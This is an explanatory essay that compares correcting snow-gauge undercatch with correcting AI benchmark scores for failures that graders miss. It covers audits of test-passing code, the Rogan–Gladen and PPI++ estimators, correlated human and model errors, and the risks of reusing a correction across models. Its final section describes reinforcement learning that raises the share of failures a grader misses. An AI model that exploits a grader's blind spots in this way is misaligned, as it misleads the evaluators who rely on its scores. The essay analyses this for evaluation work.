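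Buisán, Serrano-Notivoli and colleagues (2022), in *Adjustment of Solid Precipitation during the Filomena Extreme Snowfall Event in Spain*, corrected gauge readings from a single storm instead. Filomena brought central Spain its heaviest snowfall in five decades in January 2021, but the national gauges recorded too little water to account for the snow on the ground. The researchers discarded gauges without heaters and records with gaps or inconsistencies, then corrected hourly readings from 544 stations. All the gauges were unshielded tipping buckets, so the researchers used the formula that Kochendorfer, Earle and colleagues had fitted for that type.

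At the airport, the correction raised the total from 38.2 to 60.9 mm. The airport had no reference gauge to test this figure, but the snow there was about 50 cm deep. At that depth, 38.2 mm of water gives a density of 76 kg per cubic metre, and 60.9 mm gives 122. Buisán and colleagues expected fresh snow to be denser than 100 kg per cubic metre, which favours the corrected value. The check is rough because totals of 55 or 70 mm would also give densities above 100.

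The result also depends heavily on the temperature. Between −2 and 2 °C, the formula is

CE = 0.722 × exp(−0.0354*U*),

where *U* is the wind speed at a height of 10 m. With the storm's average wind of 4.4 m/s, the catch efficiency is 0.62, which gives 62 mm, close to the published total. Even in still air the formula gives only 0.722, so about two thirds of the added water does not depend on the wind. It probably makes up for other losses, such as snow that evaporates from the heated funnel. Below −2 °C the coefficients change to 0.7116 and 0.1925. The catch efficiency at the same wind speed is then 0.31, and the corrected total would be 125 mm. The average temperature during the storm was −0.46 °C, so the milder formula was appropriate, but a station only two degrees colder would have received twice the correction.

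Across large parts of Spain, the correction implied that gauges had missed 20–30% of the snow. Compared with the uncorrected readings, the European forecasting centre's model switched abruptly from predicting too little precipitation to predicting too much at higher elevations, where rain gave way to snow. With corrected readings, the switch disappeared. This is a good reason to suspect the gauges, since an error in measuring snow would produce this pattern. But if better agreement with the forecast counts as evidence for the correction, the corrected readings are no longer a fully independent test of the forecast. The depth of snow on the ground is better evidence because it does not depend on the model.

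### Whether to correct at all

In their 2022 review of the WMO intercomparison, Kochendorfer and colleagues say that comparisons using uncorrected snowfall readings are decades out of date. Leaving a reading uncorrected means assuming a catch efficiency of 1, which is badly wrong for an unshielded gauge in windy snow. Buisán and colleagues add a practical reason for correcting readings, which is that a sudden thaw can cause an unexpected flood if hydrologists don't know how much water is lying on the ground as snow.

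Other publications put more weight on what can go wrong. Smith and colleagues advise caution because the results varied so much between sites, and they consider corrections highly uncertain for networks that span many climates. MeteoSwiss' *Enhance existing Swiss precipitation products with particular regards to snowfall* also notes that many studies have found large scatter in the relationship between wind and undercatch, though it cites a loss of 45% at Weissfluhjoch. WMO advises publishing the measured value next to the adjusted one, which allows for both concerns.

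The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Kochendorfer co-authored the 2022 review, the Filomena study, the test at Neige and the paper by Smith and colleagues. Smith and colleagues also call correction necessary, especially at windy sites and for unshielded gauges. The evidence clearly favours correcting a seasonal snow total from an unshielded gauge, since the average catch in the later SPICE winters was less than half of the reference amount. The case is much weaker for a shielded gauge in a sheltered place. At Sodankylä, the SPICE researchers found that correction brought no significant improvement for such gauges and concluded that they may not need it.

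### Checks before using a formula elsewhere

A user should first find out how the gauge is installed, including its height and type of shield, and choose a formula fitted to the same arrangement. The user should also check whether the formula corrects to the DFAR amount or the DFIR amount, because the two corrections differ. If possible, the formula's coefficients should come from data with the same time interval as the user's. At Neige, the same SPICE formula overshot by about 5% with coefficients from half-hourly data and by about 14% with coefficients from 12-hour data.

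The wind data need as much attention as the gauge. At Marshall, obstacles sheltered the lower anemometer from some directions. Correcting the unshielded gauge with that anemometer's readings left the snow total far too low, while using wind speeds from 10 m gave 105% of the DFAR amount. Wind measured at gauge height otherwise tended to give better totals, since the user does not have to estimate how wind changes with height. Deep snow complicates this, because 1.2 m of snow leaves an anemometer mounted 2.5 m above the ground only 1.3 m above the surface.

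Next, the user can compare the station's weather with the data behind the formula. SPICE had no maritime or Arctic sites, and for some shields it recorded so little rain that Kochendorfer and colleagues advise against using the new temperature-based formula above 5 °C. If much of the snow falls in winds above the cap, the corrected total depends on a part of the curve that few measurements support. Repeating the calculation with a cap of 5 m/s shows how much that part of the curve affects the station's total.

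A separate precipitation sensor can show how often snow falls while the gauge records nothing. Where this happens often, a better shield will help more than a different formula. Smith and colleagues suggest pairing gauges with optical sensors in cold and windy places to detect small snowfalls that would otherwise be missed.

The most useful check is to run the gauge for a winter or two beside a double-fence gauge, or beside one with a very good shield if the fence is too expensive. The user can then see whether the corrected total is too high or too low and adjust the coefficients, keeping one winter's data out of the fit to test them. Where this isn't possible, the user can still compare the corrected total with the depth and density of the snow on the ground. At the Madrid airport, that comparison would have ruled out both the uncorrected 38 mm and the 125 mm that the formula for colder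 snow would have given.

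## Correcting a benchmark score for failures the grader misses

Evaluators can count the failures a grader missed by having a more careful judge regrade the same outputs. Some of the most detailed audits of this kind concern software, where automatic tests grade the code first and people then regrade it by reading it.

### Audits of code that passed its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review in a small early study. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. Staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have accepted without changes.

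Four of those 15 attempts had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one failed to do what the task asked. The number of failures that the developers' tests missed therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If only code that does the wrong thing counts, the tests caught 11 of 12 failures, a detection rate of 92%. If any code that the project cannot use without more work counts, all 15 attempts failed and the tests caught 11 of them, or 73%. Staff estimated that the four attempts needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on each task.

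A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), uses the stricter definition. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three SWE-bench Verified projects. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. On average, the share of patches they would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the benchmark's tests.

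That figure includes an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. The 0.68 plays the same role as a gauge's catch efficiency in the undercatch formula. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

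Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap varies from 16 to 30 points, so the tests clearly overstate how much of the code is usable, but by an uncertain amount.

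The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from untidy style to code that did not solve the problem. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the gap does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) counts a patch as a failure only if it behaves incorrectly. It estimates that 11% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong, which raised the AI tools' scores by 6.4 points on average. The two studies cover different systems and problems, but their different definitions of failure probably explain much of the difference between 6 and 24 points.

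Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited a harder benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. Experienced engineers most often chose incomplete tests, which let unfinished work pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Other tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that import a function by name, so a working solution without a function of that name fails.

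### Why an audit of passed work is not enough

An audit of passed outputs gives the share of passes that are really failures. The correction requires the detection rate, which is the share of all true failures that the grader catches, and the two shares can be very different. Suppose that 11% of passes are wrong, that the grader never fails good work, and that two systems each attempt 100 tasks. The first system passes 50, of which 5.5 are wrong on average, so the grader has caught 50 of 55.5 failures, a detection rate of 90%. The second system passes 90, of which 9.9 are wrong on average, so the grader has caught 10 of 19.9 failures, a detection rate of 50%.

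False alarms cause the same confusion. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and for one of 27 problems the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches. This is roughly the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of good patches that the tests reject. Calculating that rate also requires knowing how many good patches there were. An evaluator who wants both rates should therefore label a sample drawn from all the outputs, both passed and failed.

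### From recorded failures to true failures

Let *F* be the true failure rate and *f* the rate that the grader records. The grader catches a share *d* of the true failures and wrongly fails a share *a* of the true successes. The recorded failures are the sum of the two:

*f* = *dF* + *a*(1 − *F*).

Multiplying out the bracket gives *f* = *a* + (*d* − *a*)*F*, and solving for *F* gives

*F* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

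Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the grader would record even if nothing had failed. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If the grader never raises a false alarm, *a* is 0 and the equation becomes *F* = *f*/*d*, which is the gauge formula with the detection rate in place of catch efficiency.

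If a grader records failures in 10% of outputs and catches 70% of true failures, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the grader's false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Calculation | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 / 0.70 | 14.3% |
| 3% | 0.07 / 0.67 | 10.4% |
| 5% | 0.05 / 0.65 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0% |

With a false alarm rate of 3%, 1,000 outputs would contain about 104 true failures. The grader would catch 73 of them, miss 31, and wrongly fail 27 good outputs. The false alarms would nearly offset the missed failures, so the recorded total of 100 would be nearly right even though the grader would misjudge 58 outputs. With a false alarm rate of 10%, false alarms alone could explain every recorded failure. Above 10%, the formula gives a negative number, which evaluators report as 0.

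Missed failures and false alarms cancel exactly when the true failure rate is *a* / (1 − *d* + *a*). In the example with 3% false alarms, this is 0.03 / 0.33, or 9.1%. The grader undercounts failures when the true rate is higher than this and overcounts them when it is lower. As a system improves, its recorded failure rate is therefore more likely to be too high.

A safety test shows how this can change the interpretation of a score. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a model judged whether other models' answers were safe, and two experts relabelled 270 of the answers. The judge had missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper says the judge missed about one violation in ten, but this figure divides the 26 by all 270 answers, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 were unsafe, so the judge missed 13% of the violations.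 It also wrongly flagged about 13% of the roughly 75 safe answers.

The paper concludes that its measured rates of unsafe answers are lower bounds. This is true in the relabelled sample, where the judge flagged 66% of answers as unsafe and the experts flagged 72%. But the judge misses 13% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 13% of safe ones, so its errors cancel when half the answers are unsafe. If a model gave unsafe answers 20% of the time, the judge would flag about 28%, and the measured rate would be too high.

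False alarms can be much more common than this. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compares automatic grading of a data analysis system with human labels for 153 tasks. None of the graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, but the share of right answers they recognised ranged from 35% to 97% depending on the set-up. The low scores arose partly because the system's first replies were too wordy for the grader to find the number in them. With a false alarm rate of 65%, a system that answers half the questions correctly would seem to fail 82.5% of them.

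### How uncertain the corrected rate is

An evaluator has to estimate *d* and *a* from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both the grader and a more trusted judge have marked. Suppose the set contains *m*₁ true failures and *m*₂ true successes, and the benchmark itself has *n* outputs. Rewritten for failure rates, the formula that Lee and colleagues use is

variance of *F* = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *F*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *F*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₂] / (*d* − *a*)².

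The three terms in the square brackets come from the benchmark's limited size, uncertainty in the detection rate, and uncertainty in the false alarm rate. Running a model grader on more outputs is cheap, so the first term can become very small. The other two depend on human labels, which are expensive.

For the example with 3% false alarms, suppose the calibration set has 100 true failures and 100 true successes, and the benchmark is very large:

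1. The first term is close to 0.
2. The detection rate contributes 0.104² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 = 0.000023.
3. The false alarm rate contributes 0.896² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 100 = 0.000233.
4. Dividing the sum by 0.67² gives a variance of 0.00057.
5. The standard error is the square root, 0.024, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±4.7 percentage points.

The true failure rate is therefore probably between 5.8% and 15.1%. Uncertainty in the false alarm rate accounts for about nine tenths of the variance. Three false alarms among 100 good outputs are compatible with a real rate from about 1% to 8%, and that rate applies to the 90% of outputs that are good. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval, which adds one success and one failure to each calibration count and here runs from 3.8% to 14.5%.

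The uncorrected 10% lies well inside both intervals. On average it would be more accurate than the corrected figure, because it is 0.4 points too low, while the corrected figure has a typical error of 2.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology that found the same problem, and recommends checking Youden's J before trusting a correction. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies errors by 1/J, which is 1.5 here but would be 7 for a grader with a J of 0.14.

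The correction is clearly worthwhile at a higher failure rate. If the system fails 40% of the time, the same grader records a failure rate of 29.8%. The uncorrected figure is about 10 points too low, while the corrected one has a typical error of about 3 points. Lee and colleagues simulated a weaker grader and found that the ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at the few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

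### Choosing which outputs to label

Equal numbers of true failures and true successes are rarely the best use of a labelling budget. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling about ten of each to get rough error rates, then aiming for

*m*₁ / *m*₂ = [*f* / (1 − *f*)] × √[(1 − *d*) / *a*].

In the example, this ratio is 0.111 × √10 = 0.35, or 52 failures and 148 successes out of 200. The interval shrinks from ±4.7 to ±4.2 points. The rule assumes both error rates are small. A miss rate of 30% is not small, but the exact optimum of 48 failures and 152 successes is almost the same.

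Nobody knows which outputs are true failures before labelling them. Choosing more of the outputs that the grader flagged would make its detection rate look too high, because the grader has already caught any failures among them. Adding outputs that are already known to be good could make its false alarm rate look too low. The human-written patches in the METR study give a false alarm rate of zero because they all pass the benchmark's tests, but the developers wrote those tests for those patches, and a correct patch from an AI system may fail them.

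An evaluator with 200 human labels could instead ignore the grader and report the share of failures in a random sample of 200 outputs. If the true failure rate is 10.4%, the interval is ±4.2 percentage points. That is no wider than the interval from the Rogan–Gladen correction with the best allocation of labels, and it requires none of that correction's assumptions about the grader.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a narrower interval than labels alone. A grader that recognises failures and successes equally well needs to be at least 85% accurate if half the outputs are failures, and about 93% accurate if a tenth are. None of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even one of the cheaper judges was accurate enough.

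### A more efficient use of the same labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for an unlucky sample. In its tuned version, PPI++, the estimate is

*F* = failure rate in the labelled sample, according to people + *λ* × (failure rate in the whole test, according to the grader − failure rate in the labelled sample, according to the grader).

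Suppose people find failures in 24 of 200 randomly chosen outputs, or 12%. The grader flags 22 of the same outputs, or 11%, but only 10% of the whole test. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the whole test, so the estimate should be below 12%. With *λ* at 0.70, the estimate is 12 + 0.70 × (10 − 11) = 11.3%.

The number *λ* sets the grader's weight. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it is the original form of PPI. PPI++ sets *λ* to minimize the estimate's variance, so *λ* is close to 0 for a grader whose verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels. In the running example, the best value is about 0.70. The table compares the methods for 200 randomly chosen labels and a very large test.

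| Method | 95% interval around 10.4% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.5 points |
| PPI | ±3.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 points |

To reach ±3.1 points without the grader, the evaluator would need about 375 labels instead of 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. It also proves that, for pass-or-fail grades, no other standard estimator based on the same data has a lower variance than PPI++. Rogan–Gladen does worse than PPI because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It ignores the share of failures in the labelled sample, which is direct evidence about the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate.

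The difference is largest for weak graders. Chen and colleagues had two model judges predict people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The judges' Youden's J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost uninformative for a number between 0 and 100%. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. But the calibration sets contained only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. PPI++ kept the weak judges from making the estimate much worse here, but they probably did not improve it.

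PPI++ requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample from the test. Suppose the evaluator instead builds a calibration set where half the outputs are failures. The grader from the example would flag 36.5% of that set, and the original form of PPI would estimate a failure rate of 50 + (10 − 36.5) = 23.5%, more than twice the true value. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10.4%, because it requires only *d* and *a* to be the same in both sets and allows the share of failures to differ. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

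An evaluator who can label a random sample of the system's own outputs should therefore use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is better for an older or specially constructed calibration set, as long as the grader's error rates have not changed. That is doubtful when the labels come from a different model's outputs.

### When people miss the same failures as the grader

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but the labels, like the double-fence gauge, are a reference with errors of their own. The effect of those errors depends on whether people and the grader tend to miss the same failures.

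Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are true failures. The grader catches 140 of them and labellers catch 160, and neither raises false alarms. In the first case, the labellers' misses are independent of the grader's. In the second, the grader also misses all 40 failures that the labellers miss.

| | Unrelated misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that both catch | 112 | 140 |
| Failures that only the grader catches | 28 | 0 |
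| Failures that only the labellers catch | 48 | 20 |
| Failures that neither catches | 12 | 40 |
| Estimated detection rate | 70% | 87.5% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 3.3% | 0% |
| Corrected failure rate | 16% | 16% |

The true failure rate is 20%, but the correction gives 16% in both cases, the rate the labellers found. When the misses are unrelated, the estimated detection rate is right, but the 28 failures that only the grader caught look like false alarms. An evaluator who re-examines those 28 outputs can find that the grader was right. The false alarm rate is then 0, and the correction gives 14% / 0.70 = 20%, the true rate.

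When the labellers miss the same failures as the grader, the estimated detection rate is too high, so the correction is too small. Rechecking the disagreements does not help, because there are none in which the grader was right and the labellers were wrong. If the labellers missed all 60 failures that the grader missed, the grader would seem perfect and the evaluator would make no correction.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the older test finds half of all cases and the new one finds 80%. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the comparison correctly puts the new test's sensitivity at 80%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 96%. An AI evaluator who used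 96% for a grader's sensitivity when the true figure was 80% would correct a recorded failure rate of 8% to 8.3% instead of 10%, assuming no false alarms.

Labellers are less likely to miss the same failures as the grader if evaluators don't tell them its verdict. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed automatic tests, because the maintainers could not run tests themselves. They may therefore have looked less hard for faults in how the code worked. If so, the study undercounts incorrect patches. OpenAI's reviewers had to judge each task themselves before they could consult the automatic analysis.

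A different method of checking also helps. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined a sample of patches by hand, and 22 were incorrect. Half of those 22 would have passed even the developers' full set of tests, so running more of the same tests would not have found them. The researchers found them with a tool that looks for differences in how patches behave.

A second AI model is a weaker check because models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself, so each judge overrated models that were less accurate than it was. Using many judges does not remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information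 as two independent judges would.

An evaluator who knows how often the labellers make mistakes can correct the score further. In the example above, dividing the labellers' 16% by their detection rate of 80% gives 20%, whether or not they miss the same failures as the grader. Finding the grader's error rates is harder. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a formula for them, but it holds only if the grader's errors are unrelated to the labellers'. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two older medical methods that also require known error rates for the reference. To measure the labellers' error rates, the evaluator needs a more accurate judge, which often isn't available.

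### What disagreement between people reveals

Without a better judge, an evaluator can at least measure how often labellers disagree with each other. Suppose two labellers are equally accurate, are as good at recognising failures as successes, and make unrelated errors. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 68% then means that each labeller is right 80% of the time. If a system truly fails 10% of the time, these labellers will mark 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26% of its outputs as failures, and a correction fitted to their labels will move the estimated failure rate towards 26%. When failures are rare, labellers who make errors in both directions therefore push the corrected failure rate too high, while labellers who only overlook failures push it too low.

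In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people used reference answers to grade responses to questions from a memory benchmark. They agreed with each other on 93% of one set and 86% of another, about as often as each agreed with the automatic grader.

Judging research is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals and measured how often they agreed on which of two proposals was better. At first they agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. It was 77% for the final benchmark of 92 pairs, which also required a clear difference in score. The table applies the formula to all these figures.

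| Labels | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Apparent failure rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory benchmark, first set | 93% | 96% | 13% |
| Memory benchmark, second set | 86% | 92% | 16% |
| Research proposals, final pairs | 77% | 87% | 21% |
| Research proposals, confident and after discussion | 68% | 80% | 26% |
| Research proposals, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 40% |

The last two columns are rough, partly because the confident labels for research proposals are probably more accurate than the judgements used to check them. Also, if people make the same mistakes, they can agree and still be wrong, which would make the implied accuracy too high. But the table gives a sense of scale. With labels like those for the memory benchmark, an evaluator can correct a grader that misses half of all failures, but not one that misses 5%. With the first-round judgements of research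 proposals, a correction would probably do more harm than good.

Discussion improved the labels partly because it exposed simple mistakes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal. An evaluator could also have labellers discuss their disagreements. Keeping only the confident labels is riskier. That filter suited Baig and colleagues, who wanted a set of clear cases, but a calibration set has to represent the whole test, including the doubtful cases. A grader probably makes fewer mistakes on outputs that people find easy to judge, so removing the doubtful ones would make the grader's detection rate look too high.

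Another risk is assuming that the person is right whenever they disagree with the grader. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three model judges graded 1,000 proofs and together passed 45 that a human grader had failed. A stronger model regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judges on 10. If the stronger model was right and the sample was typical, the judges were wrong on only about 27 of the 45. The paper cautions that many of the disputes were about how much detail a proof needs, and that the stronger model could share the judges' errors.

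Labellers may also apply different standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five paid online crowdworkers. A single model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random and seem to have valued different things in a summary. A correction fitted to one group's labels would not reproduce the other group's judgments, so a corrected score needs a description of who supplied the labels and what they counted as a failure.

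## Reusing a grader correction on another model

An evaluator who has paid for 200 human labels on one model's outputs will want to reuse them for the next model. Meteorologists do something similar when they apply a transfer function to a distant station. At Neige, the half-hourly SPICE formulas came within about 5% of the reference. The evaluator would measure the grader's detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *a* once, then enter them in the Rogan–Gladen formula with each new model's recorded failure rate. The evaluator would then need no human labels for new models.

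### When the old error rates still apply

Lee and colleagues show that reuse is valid if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. The grader then has the same chance of catching a failure whichever model produced it, and Rogan–Gladen, unlike PPI, allows the share of failures to differ between models. In one simulation, half the test answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout.

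They expect stable error rates because evaluators usually keep the same grader and instructions. But an unchanged grader can have different error rates on different models, just as an unchanged gauge catches less of drier snow. Suppose a grader detects 95% of arithmetic mistakes and 35% of invented references. If three quarters of model A's failures are arithmetic mistakes and the rest are invented references, the grader detects 80% of them. If model B has the opposite mix, the grader detects 50% of its failures.

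Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an answer could affect the grader. As future work, they suggest measuring the grader's error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, then combining the results. This method is the closest counterpart to a transfer function, because an evaluator can measure an answer's length without knowing whether it is right. It would work only if the grader missed long wrong answers at the same rate for both models.

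### A worse model with a better score

Suppose the grader also fails 5% of good outputs from both models, and records failures in 10% of A's outputs and 9% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failure rate | 10% | 9% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| True failure rate | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Failure rate using A's correction | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Correcting B's result with the grader's error rates on B gives a failure rate of (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 8.9%. Using the grader's error rates on A instead gives 0.04 / 0.75 = 5.3%. B fails a third more often than A, but when A's error rates are used for both models, B appears to fail a fifth less often.

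The recorded rates already ranked the models in the wrong order, and a shared correction cannot change that. Fiedler shows that the false alarm rate cancels when both models use the same correction, which leaves

difference in corrected rates = difference in recorded rates / *J*,

where *J* is Youden's J, or *d* − *a*. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign, so the shared correction only stretches B's false lead from 1 point to 1.3. An evaluator who wants to know which model is better learns nothing from it that the recorded rates did not already show.

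Fiedler also derives the size of the error. Rewritten for failure rates, the error in B's corrected rate is

[(*d*_B − *d*_A) × *F*_B + (*a*_B − *a*_A) × (1 − *F*_B)] / *J*_A,

where *F*_B is B's true failure rate. In the example this is −0.30 × 0.089 / 0.75, or −3.6 percentage points, which is the gap between 8.9% and 5.3%.

The correction divides by *J* because a weak grader shrinks real differences. When *J* is 0.1, a 10-point difference between two models' true failure rates becomes a 1-point difference in the recorded rates, and the correction has to multiply by ten to recover it. But it also multiplies by ten any difference that arises because the grader treats the two models differently, since the recorded rates alone can't separate the two causes. A mismatch that shifts the recorded rate by 2.7 points puts the corrected rate off by 3.6 points when *J* is 0.75 and by 27 points when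 it is 0.1.

The formula also shows that a small change in the false alarm rate matters a lot when failures are rare. If the grader's false alarm rate were 8% for B instead of 5%, the 3-point increase would nearly cancel the effect of the 30-point drop in the detection rate.

Switching to PPI++ does not avoid the problem if the labels still come from another model. Fiedler proves that the estimate is then unbiased only if the grader's weight, *λ*, is 1/*J*. With that weight, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

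### Fiedler's tests of shared corrections

Fiedler first simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one series, *J* was always 0.05 higher for the second model, while the grader's overall quality varied. Even at moderate values of *J*, the shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often. In the other series, *J* was 0.3 for the first model and rose for the second. By the time the second model's *J* reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected scores. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed much of the bias but gave imprecise results. With separate labels, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time throughout.

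The second test used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key provides the true accuracy. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A larger model, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one.

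The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, so a positive number means that Gemma did better.

| | Math | Biology | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *J* for Gemma | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| *J* for Qwen | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 | +2.5 | +9.3 |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −8.9 | −33.0 | +12.6 | +20.8 |
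| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −3.7 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −7.3 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 | +1.1 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Fiedler calls this a sign reversal, although the uncorrected scores already had the wrong sign. The correction more than doubled the error and made the result look statistically certain. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also produced the wrong sign.

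The main cause was false alarms. Mistral Large caught similar shares of the two models' wrong answers (35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen), but it rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma's results with the grader's error rates on Qwen should therefore make Gemma's estimated failure rate about 46 points too high. The actual error was 52 points, and sampling error can account for the difference. Some of the false alarms may have been fair criticism, since a model can choose the right letter after faulty reasoning, but the correction counts them all as grader mistakes.

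Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections had the opposite problem in biology. The estimate of −0.2 was not far from the truth, but its interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead by 10 points. Because the grader's *J* is only 0.09, the PPI++ estimate for Gemma depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, which probably happened to suit Gemma better than the others did.

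Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have clearly warned against sharing a correction in biology, but not in math, where the interval for the difference in *J* included zero even though the shared correction made Gemma look 9 points less accurate than a model it matched. The uncorrected result for law was almost perfect only by luck, since the grader overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points.

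These results come from two small models and graders whose *J* never exceeded 0.67, so errors should be smaller with a better grader. But they weaken the financial case for sharing a correction, because PPI++ came closer to the true difference than the shared correction did in all four subjects, using the same total number of labels divided between the two models.

### How training changes what a grader misses

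AI developers often use graders to train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A failure that the grader misses earns the same reward as a success, so training can make that kind of failure more common. By contrast, missing some snow this winter does not make next winter's snow harder for a gauge to catch.

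Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and the grader catches 80 of the failures. Training then removes three quarters of the failures the grader would catch and none of those it would miss. The new model has 20 failures that the grader catches and 20 that it misses, so the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. Correcting the 20 recorded failures with the old detection rate gives 25 failures instead of the true 40, which overstates the improvement. If training had also increased the missed failures from 20 to 80, the model would fail as often as before, even though its recorded failures fell by three quarters.

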